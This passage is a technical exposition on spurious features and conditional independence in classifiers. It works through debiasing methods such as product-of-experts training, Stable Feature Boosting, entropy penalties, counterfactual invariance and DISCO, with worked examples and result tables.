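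*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), a study of the chest-drain shortcut, contains both kinds of selection. The researchers composed the training data so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain. This selection is based on the label and the spurious feature, and should not by itself link drains to the look of the lung. But the drain labels for CheXpert, one of the two datasets, come from a neural network that takes the whole X-ray as input, and the researchers kept only the images it labelled with high confidence. If a collapsed lung makes a drain harder to recognise, this filter selects on both the drain and the look of the lung.

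A selection rule can create dependence without any causes. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) gives the example of a purely logical rule under which, if one of two values is 1, the other must be 0. It therefore calls the term "collider bias" unhelpfully restrictive and proposes "Correlator Bias" for the general effect.

Undoing selection requires a model of how examples enter the dataset. If we know each kind of example's chance of entering, we can restore the original proportions by weighting each example by the inverse of that chance. In the cow pictures, the program keeps some combinations 20% of the time and others 80% of the time, so weights of 5 and 1.25 bring every combination back to a weighted count of 100. This fails if a combination never enters the dataset. If it had no white cows on snow, for example, there would be no pictures of them to weight.

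Conditioning on the environment may not help either. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes an environment as a collider and gives the example of photographs in which the bird is near the centre and a tree branch is near the bottom. Conditioning on such an environment creates dependence.

The data may not show whether a dependence comes from a common cause or from selection. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) studies rank constraints, which are patterns in the correlations among several variables that show how many hidden quantities could account for them. In one of its examples, with four observed variables, a hidden common cause and a selection process produce the same constraints. Someone choosing between a finer label and a model of the selection therefore cannot rely on these constraints and needs to know how the data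 were collected.

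## What methods gain from the assumption and lose without it

If shape and background are independent within each class, a classifier can evaluate each separately and then add up the evidence. Some methods use this to remove a spurious feature's influence, and others use it to exploit the feature safely.

### How the evidence adds up

By Bayes' rule, P(y | x_inv, x_sp) is proportional to P(y) P(x_inv, x_sp | y). Under the assumption the last factor splits in two, and applying Bayes' rule again to each part gives

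P(y | x_inv, x_sp) ∝ P(y | x_inv) P(y | x_sp) / P(y)

With two classes, the constant of proportionality cancels when we divide the probability of class 1 by that of class 0. Write logit p for log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Then

logit P(Y=1 | x_inv, x_sp) = logit P(Y=1 | x_inv) + logit P(Y=1 | x_sp) − logit P(Y=1)

The last term is needed because the first two both reflect how common the class is, which would otherwise be counted twice. In the earlier collection of 600 cows and 200 camels, the odds of "cow" are 3 to 1 overall, 1 to 1 for a humped animal and 7 to 1 for an animal on grass. For a humped animal on grass, the rule gives odds of 1 × 7 / 3, or a 70% probability of "cow". This matches the collection exactly, which has 105 cows and 45 camels of this kind. Without the last term, the rule would give 87.5%.

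If the two features are independent given the label, a method doesn't have to learn the probability of each combination of their values. If each feature has 100 possible values, there are 10,000 combinations, but the rule needs only 200 separate probabilities for each class, plus the share of each class. If only the backgrounds differ in a new country, only the background's term has to change.

Without the assumption, the correct value differs from the rule's by

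log [P(x_sp | x_inv, 1) / P(x_sp | x_inv, 0)] − log [P(x_sp | 1) / P(x_sp | 0)]

In the earlier dataset, where the background depended only on the hump, the rule gives a humped animal on grass a 44% chance of being a cow, but the true figure is 25%. Grass was evidence for "cow" only because it suggested that the animal had no hump, so it adds nothing once the hump is visible. The rule can also miss evidence. When the label is the XOR of two coin flips, each coin alone leaves the odds even, so the rule gives 50%, although the two coins together determine the label.

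### Training against a known shortcut

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used the rule to stop models from relying on known shortcuts. For example, a program that answers questions about pictures can often predict the answer from the first few words of the question. Their method first trains a simple "bias-only" model whose only input is the shortcut. It then trains the main model in combination with the bias-only model, multiplying their probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This second step updates only the main model, which is then used alone.

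The justification is the additive rule in its multiplied form. Let x_b be the shortcut and x_r the rest of the example. If they are independent given the label, then

P(y | x_b, x_r) ∝ P(y | x_r) P(y | x_b) / P(y)

The bias-only model supplies P(y | x_b), so the main model does best by supplying P(y | x_r). The main model still receives the whole example, because the shortcut can rarely be removed from a text. If it also used the shortcut, the combined prediction would include that evidence twice and be overconfident, which would raise the training error. Clark and colleagues leave out the division by P(y), because in some of their datasets the classes are equally common, and in others they want the main model's predictions not to depend on how common each answer is.

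They also expected the independence to fail often, because the rest of an example can show whether the shortcut is reliable. To measure the effect, they added artificial words to the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. In one version, a word at the start of the second sentence matched the label 80% of the time, regardless of what the sentences said. In another, one of two markers appeared at the end of the sentence. With one marker, the first word matched the label 90% of the time, and with the other, the word was random. The bias-only model saw only the first word. Word and marker are dependent given the label, because a word that contradicts the label usually appears with the marker for random words.

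In this second version, the main model learned to overcompensate. When the marker showed that the word was random, the bias-only model still favoured the class that the word indicated, and the main model learned to subtract that preference. Without the bias-only model, the main model gave the indicated class an average probability of 22.5%, when 33% would have been right.

Clark and colleagues therefore weakened the assumption. In their "learned-mixin" method, the main model decides for each example how much weight g(x) to give the bias-only model:

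log P(y | x) = log p(y) + g(x) log b(y) + constant

p and b are the two models' probabilities, and setting g(x) = 1 gives the plain product. On sentences with the marker, g(x) was nearly zero when the word was random and about 1.9 otherwise. The main model's average probability for the indicated class rose to 34.5%.

The weight brings a problem of its own. The main model can set g(x) to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, so a further version adds a penalty that forces the bias-only model to have some influence. The next table gives test scores, in percent, on data where the shortcut no longer works. Besides the two artificial tests, it covers four tasks:

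- questions about pictures, where the typical answer to each type of question differs between training and test data;
- sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first, which tempts models to conclude that it follows;
- passages with an added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it;
- questions about places, for a model whose training data had none.

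| Test | No correction | Product | Learned weight | Learned weight and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word, independent | 69.4 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Added word, dependent | 63.2 | 71.9 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Questions about pictures | 39.2 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Sentence pairs with shared words | 62.4 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| Passages with a misleading sentence | 42.5 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
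| Questions about places | 41.2 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 47.8 |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence because we know whether the independence holds in them. A model trained with random words in place of the informative ones scores about 79% on both tests. The product comes within 3 points of that score when the independence holds and within 7 when it fails, while the learned weight is about 3 points short in both cases.

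The product hardly helps on the questions about pictures, and one example shows how the assumption fails. Questions that begin "Is this a" usually have the answer "no", but "Is this a photo or painting?" cannot be answered "no". The learned weight was 0.00 for that question and 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?".

The last three rows are less favourable to the weaker assumption, because there the plain product beats the learned weight without the penalty. Without the penalty, that weight tended to shrink towards zero. The version with the penalty has the highest score in most rows, but Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the test data, so that version's lead is probably somewhat inflated. All of these methods also tend to lower accuracy where the shortcut still works. On passages without a misleading sentence, the score fell from 80.6 to 78.6 with the product and to 75.9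 with the penalised version.

### Learning what a spurious feature means in a new place

The main model in such a pair learns to ignore the shortcut. That is safe, but it wastes information if the spurious feature is still related to the label in the new environment, but differently. If most cows in a new country stand on sand, sand is good evidence for "cow" there. This would be easy to learn from labelled pictures from that country, but *Stable Feature Boosting*, the method proposed in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, learns it from unlabelled ones.

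The method first trains a network to learn two sets of features from the training environments. One penalty pushes the first set to have a stable relation to the label, and another pushes the two sets to be independent given the label. The classifier that uses the stable features must also be calibrated. For example, of the pictures it gives a 75% chance of being a cow, 75% should be cows.

1. For each picture, the stable classifier computes p = P(Y=1 | x_inv), and the method draws a provisional label Ŷ, called a pseudo-label, that is 1 with probability p.
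2. The method estimates how often the pseudo-labels are right in each class. For class 1 this is ε₁ = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1), which equals the average of p² divided by the average of p. For class 0, ε₀ is the same expression with 1 − p in place of p. Neither needs any true labels.
3. A second classifier learns to predict the pseudo-label from the spurious feature, which gives P(Ŷ=1 | x_sp).
4. A correction turns this into a prediction of the true label:

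   P(Y=1 | x_sp) = [P(Ŷ=1 | x_sp) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

5. The additive rule combines the result with the stable prediction, using the average of p as P(Y=1).

The independence enters twice. Step 5 needs it for the reasons already given. Step 4 needs it because the correction comes from solving

P(Ŷ=1 | x_sp) = ε₁ P(Y=1 | x_sp) + (1 − ε₀) P(Y=0 | x_sp)

for P(Y=1 | x_sp). This equation treats the pseudo-labels as equally accurate on every background within a class. A pseudo-label depends only on the shape, so that is true if shape and background are independent given the label. If cows on sand have less typical outlines than cows on grass, their pseudo-labels are wrong more often and the equation fails.

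Suppose the classes are equally common, the stable feature matches the label 75% of the time everywhere, and the spurious feature matches it 10% of the time in the new environment. The stable classifier gives each example a probability of 0.75 or 0.25, so the pseudo-labels are right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 in both classes. Among the examples whose spurious feature is 1, only 10% truly belong to class 1. The share with pseudo-label 1 is

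0.625 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.9 = 0.4

The method observes this 0.4, and the correction gives (0.4 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.1, which is the right answer.

When both features equal 1, the stable feature gives odds of 3 to 1 for class 1 and the spurious feature gives 1 to 9, so the combined odds are 1 to 3. The spurious feature outweighs the stable one whenever the two disagree, which raises the accuracy from 75% to 90%. Without the correction, the odds from the spurious feature would be 2 to 3, too weak to outweigh the stable feature, and the accuracy would stay at 75%.

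So the second classifier can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that this works with any informative stable feature, however weak, given enough unlabelled data. Weaker features need more data because the correction divides by ε₀ + ε₁ − 1. In the example, the divisor is 0.25, which multiplies any error in the observed 0.4 by four.

The proof requires the independence, and a small example from the same paper shows why it can't simply be dropped. Suppose the two features are independent fair coins. In one world the label is 1 if both coins show 1, and in another it is 1 if the stable coin shows 1 and the spurious coin shows 0. Both worlds have the same unlabelled data and the same relation between the stable coin and the label. A method that has only this information can't tell them apart, even though a spurious coin showing 1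 is evidence for class 1 in the first world and rules it out in the second. In both worlds the label is a common effect of the features.

### Results on digits, drawings and tissue

On Colored MNIST, where colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images, the test accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.7% |
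| Stable Feature Boosting before adapting | 70.6% |
| Stable Feature Boosting after adapting | 88.1% |
| Training on labelled data from the test environment | 89.9% |

Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset to test invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features on which a single classifier is the best possible in every training environment. In this dataset, that means using the shape and ignoring the colour, which limits accuracy to 75%.

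The gain from adapting depends on how informative the colour is. In test environments where colour always or never matched the label, the accuracy reached 99% to 100%. Where colour carried no information it was 69%, so the attempt to use it did little harm. A test with one part removed at a time confirmed that the correction matters. One round of adaptation reached 78.0% without it and 83.4% with it. Calibrating the stable classifier as well gave 84.9%, and repeating the procedure with the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels brought most of the rest. (In the idealised example, the uncorrected version gained nothing. A real network is less sure of some digits than of others, which probably lets the colour overrule its weaker guesses.)

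Colored MNIST is close to an ideal case. The researchers knew that shape and colour are independent given the label, so they switched off the penalty for dependence. As is common with this dataset, they also used labelled data from the test environment to choose the training settings.

PACS is a harder test, with seven classes of objects in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The network trains on three styles and classifies pictures in the fourth. There is no particular reason to think the assumption holds there, but adapting still raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in every style. On sketches, it raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%, compared with 65.6% for invariant risk minimisation.

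Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours at a hospital not in the training data. Standard training and invariant risk minimisation both reached 90.2% accuracy, and Stable Feature Boosting reached 90.3%. The researchers point out that Stable Feature Boosting can help only where enforcing stability helps. A lower learning rate and a shorter training run had already raised the two simpler methods from about 70% to about 90%, a far larger gain than any of the methods added.

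### A success where the assumption fails

The researchers also tested the method on two artificial datasets with yes-or-no features. In the first, the label causes both features and the assumption holds. Adapting raised the accuracy from 74.7% to 89.2%. The second, which appeared earlier as an example of a direct arrow from X_inv to X_sp, violates the assumption. It follows the equations

- X_inv = a fair coin
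- Y = X_inv XOR N, where N is 1 with probability 0.75
- X_sp = Y XOR B XOR X_inv, where B is 1 with a probability that depends on the environment

and N and B are independent noise. ACTIR, an earlier method that assumes that the label causes both features, reached 74.8% on the first dataset but only 43.5% on the second. Stable Feature Boosting still rose from 74.9% to 88.6%, close to the best possible 90%.

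*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* offers two explanations. The assumption may be only weakly violated in the test environment, or some weaker condition may be enough. An appendix supports the second. Without independence, the pseudo-labels' accuracy in each class varies with x_sp. Let D be the difference between the accuracies in the two classes. An uncorrected classifier errs more the further D is from zero, and a corrected one errs more the further D is from its own average. Since a quantity is usually closer to its average than to zero, the correction should usually help.

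Neither explanation fits this dataset well. In the test environment, B is 1 with probability 0.1. Among the examples with label 1, X_sp is therefore 1 in 90% of cases when X_inv is 0 and in 10% when X_inv is 1. The conditional mutual information is 0.41 bits, the same as in the dataset where the background followed the hump.

The argument about the correction doesn't help either. Substituting the second equation into the third cancels X_inv and leaves X_sp = N XOR B. Since X_inv is a fair coin, Y is independent of N, so X_sp alone gives no information about the label in any environment. A classifier that sees only X_sp can therefore do no better than a coin toss, with or without a correction, and adding its evidence to the stable prediction would leave the accuracy at 75%.

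A better explanation, which the paper does not give, follows from the same equations. Define a new feature

W = X_sp XOR X_inv = Y XOR B

The noise B is independent of both X_inv and Y, so W is independent of X_inv given Y. In the test environment, W matches the label 90% of the time, whatever X_inv is. Replacing X_sp with W loses no information, because X_sp can be recovered from W and X_inv. In terms of X_inv and W, the second dataset satisfies the assumption exactly in every environment, and its best possible accuracy is 90%, which the method nearly reached.

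The network can find W because it computes its stable and unstable features from both original features, and the penalty for dependence favors W over X_sp. Nobody has reported which features it learned, so that it learned W is an inference, but X_sp alone could not have produced the result. An easy test would be to fix X_sp as the spurious feature, in which case the method should stay at 75%.

This re-coding is like replacing the recorded brightness of the grass with the actual brightness of the scenery in the earlier example of the camera with automatic exposure. It also fixes the additive rule for the dataset in which 10% of humped and 90% of humpless animals stood on grass. "Grass XOR hump" is true for 90% of animals of every kind, so it adds no evidence beyond what the hump provides, and the rule correctly gives 25% for a humped animal on grass.

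Re-coding does not always restore independence, though. With two yes-or-no features, the only re-coding that keeps all the information is to swap "grass" and "sand" for the humped animals. This swap makes the features independent only if, in each class, the share of humped animals on grass and the share of humpless animals on grass add up to 100%. If the shares were 10% and 60%, the features would remain dependent.

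The same pattern can arise from a different causal graph. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, made a version of Colored MNIST in which the colour depends on whether the label was flipped, not on the label itself:

shape → label ← flip → colour

This is the earlier graph with a hidden cause of the label, so shape and colour are dependent within each class. The equations have the same form as in the second artificial dataset, so "colour XOR the digit's preliminary class" is again independent of the preliminary class given the label. On this version, standard training had an error of 70% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation had an error of 45%, barely better than guessing, although an error of 25% is possible using shape alone. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that overcoming correlations from a hidden common cause requires more data.

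### Minimising the variation within a class

A different use of the assumption is to filter out spurious features that look stable. If cows stand on grass equally often in every training country, comparing the countries can't reveal that the grass is unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues call such features spurious invariant features. Their remedy is to prefer a representation that varies little within each class. It adds a penalty to invariant risk minimisation, so that training minimises

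loss of invariant risk minimisation + β H(Z | Y)

where Z is the representation that the network computes from an example, H(Z | Y) is its conditional entropy and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Their theory assumes that X_inv ⟂ X_sp | Y and that the invariant feature is less uncertain within a class than the spurious one, H(X_inv | Y) < H(X_sp | Y). It also assumes that the network learns a mixture Z = aX_inv + bX_sp, and that Z and both features have variance 1 within each class. Lemma 1 states that H(Z | Y) is then at least H(X_inv | Y), with equality only if b = 0. The proof has three steps.

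1. In general, the variance of Z within a class is a² + b² plus 2ab times the covariance of the two features. Independence makes the covariance zero, so a² + b² = 1.
2. For independent variables and such weights, a known inequality says that mixing does not reduce entropy below the weighted average:

   H(Z | Y) ≥ a² H(X_inv | Y) + b² H(X_sp | Y) = H(X_inv | Y) + b² [H(X_sp | Y) − H(X_inv | Y)]

3. The bracket is positive by assumption, so any b other than zero makes H(Z | Y) larger than H(X_inv | Y).

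If we cap H(Z | Y) at H(X_inv | Y), the network can learn only the invariant feature. In practice nobody knows that value, so Nguyen and colleagues penalize H(Z | Y) instead of capping it.

Zero covariance would be enough for step 1 but not for step 2. For example, suppose that within each class

X_inv = 0.8S + 0.6T and X_sp = 0.6S − 0.8T

where S is 1 or −1 with equal probability and T is independent noise with a bell-curve distribution and variance 1. Both features have variance 1 and their covariance is zero. X_sp has the larger entropy because more of it is bell-curve noise. But they share S and T, so they are dependent, and 0.8X_inv + 0.6X_sp = S. The noise has cancelled out. S takes only two values and has a lower entropy than X_inv, so minimising the entropy would select a mixture with a large spurious part.

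### Two datasets of coloured digits

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of coloured digits. The first has ten classes, one per digit, and each digit goes with a particular colour in training but not in the test environment. The second is the two-class Colored MNIST. They compared their results with those in the 2021 paper by Ahuja and colleagues, whose "information bottleneck" penalty reduces H(Z), the overall entropy of the representation.

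| Method | Ten classes | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.3% | 17.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.5% | 16.5% |
| With the information bottleneck | 71.8% | 18.4% |
| With conditional entropy | 85.7% | 17.5% |

On artificial numerical data from six environments, the new method scored 84% and 90% on two tasks, while invariant risk minimisation scored 86% on both. The standard deviations were 17 to 19 points, so these differences are little evidence that either method is better.

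Nguyen and colleagues attribute the success on the first dataset to the independence of digit and colour given the label, and all the methods' failure on Colored MNIST to its strong spurious correlations. But shape and colour are also independent given the label in Colored MNIST, so independence cannot account for the difference.

The construction of the first dataset suggests an answer. In the 2020 paper that introduced it, Ahuja and colleagues describe a two-class version in which they pair each digit with a random colour, then keep or discard the pair with a probability that depends only on whether the colour matches the label. In the training environments they keep 90% or 80% of the matching pairs and 10% or 20% of the others. They do not flip any labels. Because they select on the label and the spurious feature, shape and colour remain independent within each class.

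The colour is then related to the label exactly as in Colored MNIST. Only the shape's relation to the label differs. If we reduce each feature to one bit, whether the digit is high or low and whether it is red or green, the uncertainties given the label are:

| | Two classes, no flipped labels | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, H(X_inv \| Y) | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Colour, H(X_sp \| Y) | 0.47 to 0.72 bits | 0.47 to 0.72 bits |

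Without flipped labels, the shape is less uncertain than the colour given the label, as the theory requires. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are flipped, which makes the shape more uncertain than the colour, so a penalty on H(Z | Y) favours the colour. The ten-class version matches the case without flipped labels, because its label is the digit itself.

These one-bit summaries are only a rough guide, because Lemma 1 is about numerical features with equal variance, and a full description of the shape would include the handwriting, which adds many more bits. The comparison assumes that the network can discard the handwriting details.

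An example from Ahuja and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The invariant features are two fair coins, X₁ and X₂. The label is X₁ XOR X₂ with occasional errors, and the spurious feature is a copy of the label with fewer errors. The graph is a chain with the label in the middle, so the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label. But the coins have two bits of entropy and the spurious feature has only one, so a preference for low entropy selects the spurious feature. Conditioning on the label doesn't change this, because the coins still have more than one bit of entropy. In this example, ruling out the spurious feature requires comparing environments.

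The method's second assumption probably does not fully explain the 17.5%. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on such data, and one that uses only shape at most 75%, so this procedure favours settings that lead the network to use colour. Invariant risk minimisation, which has no entropy penalty, reached only 16.5% in their comparison, but 69.7% in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, where the researchers chose the settings with data from the test environment.

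## When to make a representation independent of the spurious attribute

Someone who has recorded the background of every training picture can use that record in training. Many penalties push a model's output f(X) to be independent of an annotated spurious attribute A, such as grass or sand, within each class:

f(X) ⟂ A | Y

The model takes the whole image X as input, and only the penalty uses the annotation of the spurious attribute A. Independence from A is a requirement on the model, but whether it is sensible to impose depends on the data.

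### What the condition allows

Suppose that X_inv ⟂ A | Y, and let h be any predictor that uses only the invariant features. For each output v,

P(h(X_inv) = v | a, y) = Σ P(x_inv | a, y) = Σ P(x_inv | y)

where the sums run over the shapes for which h(x_inv) = v. The right-hand side does not contain a, so every predictor built on the invariant features alone meets the condition.

If shape and background are dependent within a class, the penalty can rule out the right predictor. For example, when the label is the OR of two coins, a predictor that uses only the stable coin violates the condition. The OR of both coins satisfies it, because it always equals the label and so never varies within a class.

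A model can also meet the condition and still depend on the background. Suppose half the animals in each class face left, both on grass and on sand. A model could output "yes" for left-facing animals on grass and right-facing animals on sand, and "no" otherwise. Within each class, it would output "yes" half the time on either background, so its output would be independent of the background, even though changing the background in any image would change the output.

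### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues define the stronger property that this model lacks. Write X(a) for the example as it would have been if the attribute had been a and nothing else had been altered. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to A if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all a and a′

The definition formalises a common test of language models, in which a tester changes a word that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes. An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each example, so it cannot show whether a predictor meets the definition. It can show whether the predictor satisfies an independence that the definition implies, but the causal graph determines which one, as in the earlier examples of helpfulness votes and film ratings.

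A counterfactually invariant predictor uses only the part of the input that A does not affect. If we take that part to be X_inv, we can tell from the path between X_inv and A whether they are independent given the label. There are four cases, depending on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features, and on whether a hidden common cause U or a selection process S links the label to A.

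| Direction | Path | f(X) is independent of A |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | X_inv ← Y ← U → A | within each class |
| Label causes features | X_inv ← Y → S ← A | within each class |
| Features cause label | X_inv → Y ← U → A | overall |
| Features cause label | X_inv → Y → S ← A | within each class |

The last row also requires what Veitch and colleagues call a purely spurious association, meaning that once you know A and the part of the input that A does not affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Product reviews can violate this condition. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. Sentiment and the review's other qualities then both affect the helpfulness votes, so the two are dependent given the votes.

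The theorem does not cover data in which the features cause the label and both the common cause U and the selection S are present. Neither independence follows in that case, because the path through S is open unless we condition on the label, and conditioning on the label opens the path through U.

Both kinds of independence are also definitions of fairness. If A is a protected characteristic such as sex, overall independence is called demographic parity and independence within each class is called equalized odds. When A is related to the label, a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, because its output always equals the label.

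### Experiments with matched and mismatched penalties

To turn either independence into a penalty, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. For outputs f and f′ from two independently drawn examples with A = 0, and g and g′ from two with A = 1,

MMD² = E k(f, f′) + E k(g, g′) − 2 E k(f, g)

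If the outputs have the same distribution for both values of the attribute, examples with different values are as similar on average as examples with the same value, and the result is zero. With a suitable kernel, such as a bell curve, it is zero only in that case. The overall penalty compares all examples with A = 0 to all those with A = 1. The conditional penalty makes this comparison within each class and adds up the results.

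They tested both penalties on BERT, a language model, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In the first experiment, the label was the review's score, and a random bit determined whether common words such as "the" had a meaningless suffix ("thexxxxx"). The bit matched the label in 30% of the training examples. A reviewer writes the text to explain the score, so the label causes the features and the conditional penalty is the right one. When they switched the suffix on or off, the prediction changed for 1.4% of reviews with the best conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best overall penalty. The overall penalty also lowered accuracy when it was strong enough to reduce the changes to that level.

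The next experiment used sentiment as the attribute, measured by the star rating. The label in one task was whether readers had found the review helpful, which the text causes, and in the other whether the product had the tag "Clothing", which affects the text. The researchers made sentiment and label match in 30% of the training examples, then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predictions changed. The penalty that matched the task's causal graph made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks. On the clothing task, the overall penalty made them more sensitive than using no penalty.

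The matched penalties also gave better accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed, but slightly lower accuracy on data like the training data. On the helpfulness task, a model trained without a penalty did worse than chance once sentiment matched the label 80% of the time. The researchers created the link in this task by requiring a different number of votes for positive and negative reviews. Strictly, this makes sentiment a direct cause of the label rather than an effect of a common cause, but the label is a collider in both graphs, so the overall penalty is still the right one.

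A third test used sentence pairs from MultiNLI, with the presence of a negation word as the attribute, and measured the lowest accuracy across the combinations of label and negation. The conditional penalty raised this accuracy considerably, while the overall penalty did not improve it. As explained earlier, negation and the choice of verb are dependent given the label in such sentences, so a conditional penalty can evidently help even when the independence it assumes holds only approximately.

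### Choosing the constraint from the type of relation

Kaur and colleagues propose Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization, a procedure for choosing the penalty. The user states how each annotated attribute is related to the label, and the method imposes the independence that this relationship implies. It assumes that the invariant features cause the label and that the attribute has no other link to them.

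| Relation of attribute to label | Example given by Kaur and colleagues | Output independent of the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Year of a satellite image | overall and within each class |
| Effect of the label | Background in Waterbirds | within each class |
| Common cause | Region of a satellite image | overall |
| Selection | – | within each class |

No independence constraint appears in every row, and a method that always imposes the same one provably fails on some datasets. When the invariant features also vary between environments, each constraint has to hold within each environment, as in the earlier example of the toy photographs.

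In the toy photographs, the lighting is an effect of the toy's category, so the output should be independent of the lighting within each category and environment.

| Output independent of the lighting | Accuracy in a new environment |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 65.5% |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each category | 79.7% |
| Within each category and environment | 85.4% |

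Every constraint helped, even the wrong ones, but Kaur and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using data that resembled the test environment, which hides much of the danger of a wrong constraint. When they increased the strength, accuracy fell below 40% under the constraint that ignores the category but hardly changed under the correct one. The conflict described above probably explains the drop. Lighting and category are strongly related in training, so a model that recognises every toy correctly violates the wrong constraint, and a strong enough penalty forces it to make mistakes.

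The result was similar with two attributes, where the lighting was an effect of the category and the camera angle was unrelated to it. Accuracy was 69.6% with the correct constraints, 65.1% when the researchers swapped the two types of relation, and 64.0% with standard training.

The method also beat 14 other methods on toys, coloured digits and Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, it was 84.5% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 66.0% for standard training and 78.5% for the best competing method. But the comparisons between constraints are better evidence for the theory, because the other methods did not receive the lighting or colour annotations for the toys and digits.

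### Measuring dependence by distances

The kernel penalty described above compares groups of examples, so it works best when the label and the attribute each take a few values. A patient's age or the direction of a light source has to be divided into bins first. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, avoid the bins by using conditional distance correlation, which compares pairs of examples instead. For the examples of one class:

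1. Compute the distance between the model's outputs for every pair of examples, and separately the distance between their attributes.
2. From each distance, subtract the average distance of each of the two examples to all the others, and add back the average over all pairs.
3. Multiply the two adjusted distances for each pair and average the products. This gives the squared distance covariance.
4. Rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.

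For ordinary numerical data, the result is zero in the limit of many examples exactly when output and attribute are independent within the class.

Suppose half the cow pictures show sand, and the model gives all of them a 0.5 probability of "cow". The other half show grass, and the model gives 0.1 to half of these and 0.9 to the rest. The average output is 0.5 on both backgrounds, so output and background are uncorrelated. But two pictures with different backgrounds differ in their outputs by 0.4 on average, and two with the same background by only 0.2. The squared distance correlation is 0.45. (The maximum mean discrepancy would also detect this dependence.)

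If the label is a number, few examples share exactly the same value, so the method gives more weight to examples with similar labels. Calculating the measure directly takes memory that grows with the cube of the batch size. Kavak and colleagues rearrange the sums so that memory grows only with the square, which makes the measure practical as a penalty for neural networks.

They assume a graph in which the label causes the input. The attributes may share a common cause with the label, be linked to it by selection, or be effects of it that also affect the input. They prove that if the output is independent of all these attributes given the label, none of them contributes to the relation between label and output. One penalty therefore covers every type of link between attribute and label, which agrees with the first two rows of the table of paths. The theorem requires every such attribute to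 be annotated, and the method needs each attribute value to occur with each label, however rarely.

The table below compares the exact version of the penalty, sDISCO, with standard training and the best of seven other methods on each dataset. The last column is for a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. The first two rows give R² (the share of the variation the model explains), the next three give accuracy averaged over the classes, and the last gives accuracy on the worst group.

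| Task (spurious attribute) | Standard training | sDISCO | Best other method | Unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical position of a shape (horizontal position) | 0.417 | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.757 |
| Brightness of a blob (brightness of a second blob) | 0.281 | 0.751 | 0.748 | 0.889 |
| Direction of a face (direction of the light) | 0.607 | 0.770 | 0.708 | 0.976 |
| Sex of a person in a photograph (skin tone) | 0.744 | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.904 |
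| Waterbirds | 0.730 | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.908 |
| MultiNLI (negation) | 0.616 | 0.760 | 0.755 | – |

The penalty recovers much of the performance lost to the spurious correlation, but it clearly outperforms the other methods only on the shapes and the direction of the face. The conditional kernel penalty imposes the same independence but reached just 0.627 on MultiNLI. Veitch and colleagues had found that it gave a large gain on the same sentences, so the result evidently depends on the language model and the training details as well as on the independence.

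In most of these datasets, the researchers controlled how the attribute was related to the label, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the assumed graph is wrong.

Puli and colleagues objected in a 2021 paper that such a constraint is too strict, because the best representation of an input may have to depend on the spurious attribute. Kavak and colleagues reply that their penalty applies only to the final output, so the network's inner layers can still use the attribute. This works for a cow photographed in dim light. The network needs the brightness of the scene to work out the colour of the coat, but the inferred colour need not depend on the brightness. The reply fails if the invariant feature varies with the attribute. In Kavak and colleagues' example of predicting Alzheimer's disease, the spurious attribute is age. If older patients tend to have more advanced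 damage, an output that accurately reflects the damage will depend on age among patients with the same diagnosis, and will be penalised for it.

### When nobody annotated the attribute

All these penalties need a record of the attribute. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, try to do without one by comparing environments. Their method, ACTIR, learns a predictor of the form

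fᵉ(X) = g(X) + Mᵉ h(X)

on the scale of log-odds. The function g is the same in every environment, h collects the features whose relation to the label varies, and the weights Mᵉ belong to environment e. In a new environment, a few labelled examples are enough to fit new weights.

In the assumed graph, the label is a cause of the input, and a hidden common cause links the label to the spurious factor. Only the distribution of this common cause changes between environments. Jiang and Veitch also assume that the stable part of the input does not affect the unstable part, so g(X) ⟂ h(X) | Y if one function uses only the stable part and the other uses only the unstable part.

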